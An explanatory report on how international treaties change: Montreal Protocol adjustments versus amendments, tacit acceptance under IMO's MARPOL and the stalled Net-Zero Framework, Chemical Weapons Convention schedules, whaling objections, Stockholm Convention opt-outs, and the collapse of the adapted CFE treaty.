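That was the last time the parties substantially tightened a limit by adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists only one later adjustment, from a 2018 meeting in Quito, where the parties widened the uses allowed for the small quantities of HCFCs that remained to include, for example, servicing fire protection equipment. Seven meetings have adopted adjustments, five of them in the 1990s.

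### New chemicals need an amendment

The parties can add a chemical to the protocol only by amendment, not by adjustment. Article 2(10) requires them to follow the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the 1985 treaty to which the protocol belongs.

At four meetings the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, which allows a direct comparison of the time from adoption to entry into force:

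| Meeting | Adjustments, binding all parties | Amendment, binding only those that had ratified |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Montreal, 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8 months | 27 months |

The comparison makes the amendments look faster than they were, because they needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force and many parties took far longer to join. Every annual meeting from 1991 to 2014 adopted a decision on the state of ratification, according to an Ozone Secretariat index.

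Slow ratification also limits which countries an adjustment binds. The London Amendment added carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, with a phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen the parties used an adjustment to bring that date forward to 1996. But the adjustment did not bind parties that had not ratified the London Amendment, because they had no carbon tetrachloride limit to adjust.

The most recent amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many air conditioners and refrigerators. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to reduce them in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiations. By then HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate it would double in five to seven years.

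The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. It requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and must cut HFCs by 80 percent by 2045, while a smaller group that includes India starts in 2028 and must cut them by 85 percent by 2047. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world HFC production and consumption fell in 2024 after peaking in 2023.

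By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The other 22, among them Algeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, still have no HFC limits under the treaty ten years after the amendment was adopted, whereas an adjustment would have bound them within a year.

Now that HFCs are in the treaty, the parties can speed up their schedule by adjustment, though an adjustment would bind only the 176. Some campaigners and researchers want them to move faster. *A Fast hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) Phase Down is Less Expensive than Slow!* (2025), from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an advocacy group, promotes a paper arguing that a quicker reduction would cost less than the present one. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026), written for the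 Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also calls for ways to accelerate the transition. No party appears to have turned these ideas into a formal proposal. When the parties met in Kigali again in November 2026, their hardest negotiations were about money.

### Decisions that are not adjustments

The parties also adopt many ordinary decisions at their annual meetings to interpret the treaty, set budgets and grant exemptions. In 2023, for example, they adopted a decision on countries whose HFC baselines were affected by the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They did not adjust the HFC schedule itself.

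The legal force of the parties' consensus decisions is less clear than that of adjustments. The Ozone Secretariat's 1993 handbook calls these decisions "an important supplementary body of law". The legal scholar Annecoos Wiersema argues in *The New International Law-Makers* that they can influence a treaty's requirements in many ways. She adds that a decision such as a new allocation of ozone-depleting chemicals has little meaning apart from the treaty duties behind it.

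A US court had to decide the question in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). The treaty required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. American farmers used methyl bromide to fumigate soil and had no good alternative for some crops. For 2005, the parties approved critical uses in the United States equal to 35 percent of its 1991 consumption. New production and imports could supply up to 30 percentage points of that, and the rest was to come from existing stocks.

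The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to carry this out. The NRDC sued, arguing that the rule allowed too much new methyl bromide. The parties had earlier decided that countries should permit new production only where stocks could not meet the need, and the NRDC thought American stocks were large enough to replace more of the new production.

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the challenge, holding that the parties' decisions were political commitments between governments and not law that an American court could enforce. The court reasoned that if they were law, then either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body, or the treaty could change without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Both possibilities raised serious constitutional problems. Other parties could still object to US actions, but only through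 diplomacy.

The case did not test adjustments, which have a firmer basis in American law. The Senate consented to a treaty that stated how adjustments would be made and that they would bind every party. Congress then used the Clean Air Act to define the Montreal Protocol as including adjustments and to require the EPA to speed up its schedule if the protocol's became faster. An adjustment therefore applies to American companies through a statute Congress had already passed. The constitutional worry about delegating power abroad could in principle apply to adjustments too, but a challenger would have to overcome both the treaty's text and the statute.

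A country without such a statute may need new legislation to carry out an adjustment. The adjustment would still bind it internationally after six months, so the country could be in breach while its parliament debated.

### Why governments accepted this

One explanation is that substitutes made the limits cheap to meet. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. Adjustments that tightened the limits benefited companies that had invested in substitutes, because the old products disappeared sooner. This is close to the reverse of the hold-up problem, in which the ease of changing a treaty discourages investment. Methyl bromide also fits the explanation, since governments asked for exemptions where substitutes were poor.

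Substitutes do less to explain why governments agreed to the procedure in 1987, when nobody could be sure how well the substitutes would work. Companies also developed them partly because of the limits. However, a government that joined in 1987 accepted only a 50 percent cut over a decade, and saw the evidence on alternatives before it had to accept more.

For developing countries, money was probably more important. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It also states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this support. If a developing country reports that it cannot meet its limits because funding fell short, the other parties must meet to consider the matter before starting non-compliance proceedings against it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992,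 after the London meeting agreed on the fund. When the parties adopted the faster HCFC schedule in 2007, they also promised stable and sufficient funding.

That promise is now under some strain. During the November talks, allAfrica (2026) reported that the treaty's technology and economics panel had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year package was almost $1 billion. Developing countries seem unlikely to agree to a faster HFC schedule on these terms.

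Trade restrictions gave governments a reason to join and to stay. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. The London Amendment also treated a party that had not accepted the limits on a chemical as an outsider for that chemical. An outsider could avoid the bans by showing that it complied fully anyway. A country that left to avoid an adjustment would therefore have lost its foreign suppliers and customers.

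The Kigali Amendment suggests that trade bans are not always needed to get countries to ratify. Its ban on HFC trade with countries outside the amendment does not start until 2033, yet 176 parties have already ratified. Some may have done so because of the coming ban, but the prospect of funding and the availability of substitutes probably did more to persuade them.

The expert panels, which include engineers from the industries concerned, also helped by giving all parties the same estimate of what is feasible and when. A government has a reason to exaggerate the cost of a new limit, and the others cannot easily check its claims. The panels' influence is limited, as the gap between the estimated and agreed funding for 2027–2029 shows, and they can't make governments act on their findings. For example, scientists have measured more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than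 countries' reports can account for. The parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

These influences are difficult to separate because most of them were present from the early 1990s and all the parties stayed. Governments may also have given up less than the text of Article 2(9) implies. As long as the parties decide by consensus, a government that strongly objects can hold up an adjustment at the meeting, and it is mainly parliaments that have lost their chance to refuse. But consensus also allows a few reluctant governments to prevent a limit from being tightened at all.

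## What happens when a change takes effect unless states object?

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every party, even those that voted against it. Few other treaties give a meeting of the parties that much power. A more common compromise is tacit acceptance, under which a government counts as agreeing to a change unless it objects by a deadline. A government that objects in time can usually stay in the treaty without being bound by the change.

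### Why shipping gave up on ratification

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is responsible for more than 50 treaties. Under the early ones, an amendment entered into force only after a large share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* explains that under this *explicit acceptance* procedure, an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the original treaty had needed, especially once many states had joined. Governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, but none got enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that included the amendments.

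The 1954 convention on oil pollution had the same trouble. Its parties adopted rules on the tanks of oil tankers in October 1971, and i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* still lists them as not in force. These changes could fail without any opposition if most governments were busy with something else.

Under tacit acceptance, governments that do nothing are counted as accepting an amendment, instead of holding it up. Governments wrote the procedure into the 1972 rules on preventing collisions, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships (MARPOL) and the new SOLAS convention of 1974. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, according to IMO. By the early 2020s, governments had amended the 1974 convention 58 times, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by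 the shipowners' association BIMCO, calls tacit acceptance the norm of the past 50 years for both SOLAS and MARPOL.

### How MARPOL counts objections

MARPOL has short articles and long technical annexes. Article 16, as it appears in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), sets out the usual steps for changing an annex:

1. IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the responsible committee considers it.
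2. The committee adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them do so, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not refused it.

A change therefore takes effect at least 16 months after adoption and 22 months after circulation, compared with about 14 months after circulation for the Montreal Protocol's 1995 adjustments.

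A party can also announce that an amendment will not bind it without its express approval. Costa Rica went further when it joined MARPOL in November 2025 by attaching a reservation about how amendments under Article 16 take effect, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

Changes to the articles and new annexes still require explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, which together must have at least half of the world's tonnage. When the committee adopts an ordinary annex amendment, it can also choose to require explicit acceptance.

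The choice between explicit and tacit acceptance can decide whether an amendment takes effect. Suppose an annex has 90 parties and, after the committee adopts an amendment, 25 governments accept it, 15 object and 50 do nothing. Under explicit acceptance the amendment fails because it needs 60 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it would take 30 objections to block the amendment, so it enters into force and binds the 75 parties that did not object.

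The example leaves out tonnage, which gives a few governments much more weight than others. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's merchant fleet, mostly for owners based elsewhere. If one or two other large registries joined them, they could stop any amendment.

When a single government refuses a MARPOL amendment, its ships benefit only if they stay away from ports in countries that have accepted it. Under MARPOL, the government counts as a non-party for that amendment only, but parties must give non-parties' ships "no more favourable treatment" than other ships. If the Netherlands has accepted a rule and the United States has refused it, an American ship calling at Rotterdam still has to comply.

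### The Net-Zero Framework

IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee tested this system hardest when it tried to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 it approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The framework would set falling limits on ships' emissions per unit of energy used, and charge ships that exceed them. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

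IMO (2025) describes the framework as a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution. Unlike a new annex, a new chapter did not need explicit acceptance. Several governments thought that raising money went beyond the scope of MARPOL, though IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could decide to allow it. The plan, which BIMCO calls a timeline "with no room for deviation", was to adopt the text at an extraordinary session in October 2025, so that it could enter into force late in 2027 and ships could start monitoring their emissions on 1 January 2028.

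The United States stayed away from the April meeting and then campaigned against the framework over the summer. On 10 October, days before the session, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation said they were considering visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions against countries that supported the framework.

At the session, opponents also proposed adopting the framework under explicit acceptance. Many governments supported this, while others insisted on the usual method. Explicit acceptance would have made the timetable unworkable, because the text contained fixed dates that began soon after the 16-month minimum. Some requirements might have become retroactive by the time the amendment entered into force, if it ever did. Article 16 lets the committee choose the method of acceptance but does not specify the majority required for that choice.

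The committee never voted on the framework. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Adjourning needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption needed two thirds. If the same 106 governments had voted on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes, compared with the 49 cast against adjourning. The comparison is rough because only parties to the annex can vote on amending it, but it suggests the framework might have failed even without the motion.

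Tacit acceptance probably made the fight over adoption harder. A government with serious objections had to act before the vote, because it could not avoid the amendment later just by not ratifying it. The United States could have refused the framework for itself or left MARPOL, but either way its ships would still have faced the charge in other countries' ports. It could, however, put pressure on other governments over their votes.

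### A second year without a vote

The adjournment moved the earliest possible entry into force to 1 March 2028, according to *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) by DNV, a company that certifies ships. When the committee met again in spring 2026, 55 countries supported the framework, a majority but well short of two thirds, and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to *Progress with Net Zero Framework* by IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters' associations.

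Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework came through a September working group largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. A second working group in November went worse. Most of the governments that spoke still backed the April 2025 design, according to University College London researchers whose account appears in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But some governments objected even to formally recognizing a summary of the informal talks led by Japan and Singapore.

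The committee's next regular session opened on 30 November. IMO had reserved Friday 4 December to reconvene the extraordinary session, the only meeting that could adopt the framework. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that on the opening morning IMO gave that day to the regular session instead. The framework therefore could not be put to an adoption vote.

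The week ended with an outline for a new legal text, and Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. A single emissions limit would replace the two-tier system at first and split into two later, but the outline gives no figures and no date for the split. Shipping companies could also meet their targets by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly for a profit, rather than paying into the fund. This option came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Tonga complained that the outline only put off the major disputes until the next session.

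Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin on 1 January 2030. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He thought forcing a decision at the expense of unity would complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. According to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026), Dominguez also said the April 2027 talks would be about the new text and not the approved framework, although the framework is technically still under consideration.

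His view has some merit. Customs officers and port inspectors in more than a hundred countries would have to apply these rules, and a government that lost the vote might not try very hard. But a minority has learned that it can get better terms by holding out. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may weaken the framework to reach consensus, while shipowners order more vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades.

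Negotiators are also considering a periodic review of the emissions limits, using data on which fuels and technologies are available. The review might make the rules easier to accept for governments that doubt the fuels will exist in time, but it would be less persuasive to those that oppose any charge.

### The rule that passed

In spring 2026, between the two failed attempts, the same committee adopted an emission control area for the North-East Atlantic. It stretches from Greenland to Portugal, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Ships there must use fuel with no more than 0.10 percent sulphur, and new ships must meet a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides.

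The committee finished its session on 1 May 2026, and IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) gives the area's entry into force as 1 September 2027, 16 months later. The sulphur limit applies a year after that. The nitrogen limit covers ships ordered from 1 January 2027, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*, so shipyards have to prepare for it before the amendment enters into force.

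The Atlantic area and the Net-Zero Framework were both amendments to the same annex under the same procedure, and IMO had bundled them in October 2025, so the adjournment held up both. BIMCO called the area and two other uncontroversial changes "hostage" amendments and correctly expected governments to move them to the spring session. Separating the Atlantic rule from the Framework delayed it by about six months.

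The Atlantic rule required governments to agree on less than the framework did. The coastal states asked for the rule in their own waters, suitable fuel was already on sale, and other regions had similar areas. The framework would have applied everywhere, required scarce, expensive fuels, and created a large international fund. Tacit acceptance avoided years of delay while parliaments approved the Atlantic rule, but it could not help a measure that lacked two thirds of the votes.

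### What one objection does elsewhere

Other treaties also give parties a fixed time to object, but the effect of an objection varies:

| What can change | Who adopts or recommends it | Time to object | Effect of one objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL annexes | Two thirds of parties voting | At least 10 months | The objector is exempt |
| Chemical Weapons Convention lists and technical rules | An executive council | 90 days | All parties decide at a conference |
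| Whaling limits | Three quarters of members voting | 90 days, extended if anyone objects | The objector is exempt |
| Stockholm Convention list of banned chemicals | Consensus, or three quarters as a last resort | One year | The objector is exempt |

### Adding nerve agents to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has lists called schedules that name the chemicals parties must declare and open to inspection. Amending the convention's main text is very difficult because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. If no state votes against it, every state that voted in favour must still ratify it.

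Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a faster route for all changes to the schedules and for technical changes to most other parts of the annexes. A party sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the convention. Within 90 days, an executive council of 41 states recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. The recommendation stands unless a party objects within the next 90 days. If one does, all the parties decide at their next conference, by two thirds of those voting if they cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after official notice of the approval, and no party can opt out.

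In 1999 the parties used this route to let laboratories ship tiny medical samples of the toxin saxitoxin without 30 days' notice. They did not change the schedules until after March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the schedules did not list. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed on 16 October 2018 to add two families of Novichoks. The council recommended their proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019, but did not recommend a rival Russian proposal that covered more chemicals. Russia objected to the joint proposal, so the decision went to the conference. On 27 November 2019 the parties adopted both the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus. The notice went out on 10 December and the changes became binding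 on 7 June 2020.

The whole process took 600 days, instead of the roughly 360 it would have taken without Russia's objection. The objection gave Russia a second chance for its own list, but could not by itself have blocked the change or exempted Russia from it. A vote was also a real possibility. In June 2018 the parties had voted by 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The prospect of another vote probably gave Russia a reason to settle.

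The stakes were fairly low, however, because the convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules listed it. Governments were deciding what to declare and inspect, and no party had to give up a weapon it had been allowed to keep.

### Norway stayed in the whaling treaty and Japan left

The 1946 whaling convention lets a member object to a new catch limit within 90 days, or somewhat longer if another member objects first. The limit then does not apply to that member until it withdraws its objection. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, one vote more than the required three quarters, to stop all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Norway and Japan filed objections.

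Norway has kept its objection ever since and is still a member. It stopped commercial whaling for a few years, but resumed it in 1993 and now sets its own quotas.

Japan withdrew its objection to protect its fishing in US waters, which was worth far more than its whaling. American law allowed the US government to cut a country's fishing rights there if it undermined the whaling rules. Japan stopped commercial whaling by 1988 but lost its American fishing rights anyway. By then the deadline for objecting had long passed, so Japan could not object again.

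Japan continued to hunt under a clause that permits whaling for science, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan then designed a new programme, and in September 2018 it proposed catch limits for plentiful species and an easier voting rule for setting them. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. On 26 December Japan announced that it would leave, just before the convention's 1 January deadline for giving notice. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and its whalers went out the next day.

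The comparison supports the idea that an opt-out can keep a dissatisfied state in a treaty. Iceland's case does too. Iceland did not object to the whaling ban in 1982, and it left the treaty in 1992. It returned ten years later with a reservation to the ban, which amounted to the opt-out it could have claimed in 1982. Other members voted narrowly to readmit it.

Three countries are a small sample, though, and they differed in other ways. Japan wanted to hunt on the high seas, where its fleet attracted far more opposition than Norway's boats did near home. The United States also considered trade sanctions against Norway but never imposed them. An opt-out only helps a state that can withstand the consequences of using it.

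What the treaty gained by keeping Norway is also debatable, since Norway hunts under limits that the commission did not set. Whales did better after Japan left, at least in the Antarctic. Japan killed 333 minke whales in its last season there, but when it withdrew it lost the scientific exemption it had relied on and confined its hunting to its own waters.

### What opt-outs cost the other parties

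The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. It began with 12 substances, and the parties can add more. A new listing binds a party unless it refuses within a year. When it joins, a party may instead declare that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them. Australia, China and India did this. By the early 2020s the parties had added 20 substances, of which China had accepted 11, India eight and Australia none.

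Even with only two countries, the result is hard to follow. Of the 20 new restrictions, 11 apply to China and eight to India, so from these totals alone, anywhere from zero to eight could apply to both.

With more parties and more refusals, a treaty divides quickly. Among six parties, which form 15 pairs, one refusal is enough to keep a third of the pairs under the old rules:

| Parties that refuse the change | Pairs under the new rules | Pairs under the old rules |
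|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |

If two parties to a six-party treaty each refuse a different change, the treaty has four versions. Six pairs of parties are bound by both changes, four pairs by only the first, four by only the second, and the two objectors by neither in their dealings with each other.

When a change restricts a pollutant, the number of pairs of states an objection affects matters less than how much of the pollutant the objecting state makes. An objection by China can leave a large source outside the new limits, while one by a country with no chemical industry makes almost no difference to the other states.

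Treaties can make refusing a change less attractive. The Stockholm Convention treats a party that has not accepted a chemical's listing as a non-party for that chemical, so other parties may export the chemical to it only under extra conditions. MARPOL's port rule is stronger because almost every shipowner needs foreign ports. Weapons limits have no obvious equivalent to these rules, so one rival's refusal can easily lead to others.

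## Why did the update of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe fail?

Amendments to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) could take effect only after every party had approved them, which kept rivals on the same terms. The parties made one modest revision under this rule in 1996–97. They agreed on a much larger one in 1999, but it never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

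### Equal ceilings for two groups

Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. Sixteen belonged to NATO, the alliance led by the United States, and six to the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) lists the members of each group by name and gives both groups the same ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

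| Weapon | Ceiling for each group | Limit on the flanks (active units) |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 4,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 5,900 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | None |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | None |

The treaty was meant to prevent a large surprise attack. Its limits on the flanks, the northern edge of the treaty area around Norway and Leningrad and the southern edge around Turkey and the Caucasus, made an encircling attack harder. Parties also had to exchange detailed data on their forces and accept inspections. By May 1996 they had carried out more than 2,500 inspections and eliminated more than 58,000 weapons.

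Each group divided its ceilings among its members. A state could raise its own share on 90 days' notice if another member of its group gave up the same amount. The treaty had no similar procedure for a state that changed groups. The drafters foresaw the possibility, since the treaty lets any party call an extraordinary conference if a state announces that it will leave its group or join the other. But the conference could only discuss the problem. All the parties had to approve and then ratify any amendment.

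### How the arithmetic broke

When the treaty entered into force in November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Eight former Soviet republics had divided the Soviet share of the permitted weapons among themselves that May. Czechoslovakia then split, which brought the number of parties to 30. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the treaty's framework when they became independent in 1991 and stayed outside it.

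The tank limits show how NATO enlargement changed the balance. The treaty allowed the western and eastern groups 20,000 tanks each. Under the national ceilings that the parties listed in 1999, the eastern group's total consisted of 13,150 for the former Soviet republics, including 6,350 for Russia, and 6,850 for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. All six of these countries joined NATO between 1999 and 2004. If they had taken their shares with them, the western ceiling would have risen to 26,850 and the eastern ceiling would have fallen to 13,150.

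Eastern states that joined NATO legally remained in the eastern group, because the treaty named them as members of it. Poland's tanks therefore still counted together with Russia's, although Poland was now in the opposing alliance. Russia complained that NATO was getting around the group ceilings. Dunay (2023), writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, replies that the ceilings were high enough to accommodate the new members' weapons. Even so, equal ceilings for the two groups no longer reflected the actual military balance.

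### The repair that worked

Russia's first complaint was that the treaty restricted its forces too tightly within its own territory. From early 1993 it argued that the flank limits were too low for the North Caucasus, where it went to war in Chechnya the following year. It also needed room for troops returning from Central Europe. Its share of the flank limits was 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured combat vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces. By the November 1995 deadline, Russia had met its overall ceilings but still exceeded the flank limits.

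NATO governments did not accept all of Russia's claims, but the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997) reports that they agreed the new borders and Russia's low limit for armoured vehicles raised legitimate questions. The parties settled the matter on 31 May 1996 at their first review conference. Their Flank Document kept the numerical limits but shrank the zone, removing the Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions and part of Rostov from Russia's flank, and Odessa from Ukraine's. As a result, Russia could keep 3,700 armoured combat vehicles in the original zone from 1999, almost three times as many as before. In return, it accepted extra inspections and more frequent reporting.

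All 30 parties had to approve the document. They first set a deadline of 15 December 1996, then extended it to 15 May 1997. If they missed it, the whole deal would be open to review. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Final document of the first conference* records that 11 parties, including Russia and the United States, deposited their approvals in the last three days, four of them on the final day.

Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine were wary of approving the Flank Document because they feared that Russia would use it to justify keeping troops on their soil. Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* describes a Senate hearing at which Joseph Biden asked the Clinton administration, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" The Senate gave its consent on condition that NATO affirm that no party could station forces in another country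 without that country's freely expressed consent. NATO did so, and several of the worried governments attached their own statements. The Russian troops stayed, but the Flank Document entered into force within a year of its adoption.

### What the 1999 agreement would have changed

Meanwhile, the parties had begun negotiating a full replacement for the two-group system. They signed the Agreement on Adaptation in Istanbul on 19 November 1999, at a summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum that includes Russia and the Western states.

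The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2001), gives each party a national ceiling on what it owns within the treaty area and a territorial ceiling on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, including those of its allies. Germany, for example, may own 3,444 tanks and have 4,704 on its territory, which leaves room for at least 1,260 foreign ones. Foreign forces also need the host's explicit consent or a UN Security Council resolution.

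NATO's original 16 members reduced their combined tank ceiling from 20,000 to 15,574. Including the six former Warsaw Pact countries brought the total to 22,424. That was still three and a half times Russia's ceiling, but the updated treaty would have given each state its own ceiling, which would have stayed the same whichever alliance the state joined.

The agreement would also have let parties change their ceilings without ratification. Poland, with national and territorial ceilings of 1,730 tanks, could have raised both by up to 150 in five years if other parties lowered theirs by the same total. A larger increase would have taken effect by tacit acceptance unless any party objected within 60 days.

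An accession clause in the updated treaty would have let other European members of the OSCE join. It was the obvious way to bring in the Baltic states, but every party had to approve each applicant's terms, and no state could apply until the update was in force.

For that to happen, all 30 parties had to ratify. The agreement would then have replaced the original text completely, so there would never have been two versions of the treaty. Apart from this, it was set up quite differently from the Flank Document:

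| | Flank Document | Agreement on Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | May 1996 | November 1999 |
| Approvals needed | 30 | 30 |
| Deadline for approval | December 1996, then May 1997 | None |
| Parts applied before entry into force | Freeze on Russian forces in the flanks, extra data and inspections | None |
| How parties handled Russian troops abroad | Statements about consent | Russian promises to reduce or withdraw them |
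| Approvals deposited | 30 | 3 |

### The Istanbul commitments

At the same summit in Istanbul, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and reduce those in Georgia. In the *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* (1999), it agreed to cut its forces in Georgia to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces by the end of 2000. These Istanbul commitments were political and not legally binding, although the preamble of the Agreement on Adaptation takes note of them.

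NATO members decided not to ratify the updated treaty until Russia had carried out its 1999 commitments to withdraw troops. Civil Georgia's *NATO Urges Russia to Implement 1999 Commitments for Troop Withdrawal* reports that NATO made this condition official in its June 2004 communiqué, after Russia had missed its deadlines.

Belarus deposited its ratification in October 2000, Kazakhstan in November 2003 and Russia in December 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Ukraine ratified but never deposited its ratification, so it didn't count. In a statement attached to Russia's ratification, the Russian parliament accused NATO members of inventing pretexts for delay and pointed out that all the parties had promised in Istanbul to ratify quickly. It also complained of "grey areas" in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania,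 which had joined NATO in 2004 and where the treaty set no limit on allied forces.

Russia kept some of its promises. It reduced its ammunition stocks in Moldova, and in March 2006 it signed an agreement to leave its bases in Georgia. The hardest cases were in breakaway regions, including a base at Gudauta in Abkhazia and the Russian forces in Moldova's Trans-Dniester. In May 2006, at the third review conference, Russia proposed bringing the 1999 agreement into force by the end of 2007. NATO members again insisted that Russia withdraw its troops first, and the conference ended without a final document.

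### Suspension and withdrawal

Russia called an extraordinary conference in June 2007 and presented six demands. Two of them, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, were a cut in the total weapons NATO members could hold and the entry into force, or at least temporary application, of the 1999 agreement. None of the six won full support. NATO members began to prepare a package that combined progress on ratification with progress on the Russian troops, but they presented it only later that year, after President Vladimir Putin had announced on 14 July that Russia would suspend the treaty in 150 days.

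Russia's suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. Russia stopped inspections and detailed reporting but continued to provide overall totals. The treaty has a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Russia argued that the right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend. The United States, Canada and several others rejected this argument, and the United Kingdom and Turkey reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach.

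For the next four years NATO members kept sending Russia data and received very little back. The war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 halted serious discussion of the 1999 agreement for a time. In 2010 and 2011 the 30 parties and six newer NATO members held informal talks, which failed over the conflicts in Georgia and Moldova. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it and its allies, along with Georgia and Moldova, would stop giving Russia data and accepting its inspections.

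The other parties continued to apply the treaty among themselves. It still operated, at least on paper, in 406 of the 435 pairs formed by its 30 parties. The 29 pairs that included Russia mattered most, because Russia had by far the largest army in the eastern group.

Russia left the treaty's consultative body in March 2015 and gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, more than a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The withdrawal took effect on 7 November, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. Poland suspended it at once, the United States after 30 days and Germany after 150. Belgium justified its suspension by citing a fundamental change of circumstances and gave Russia's invasion as the first reason, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

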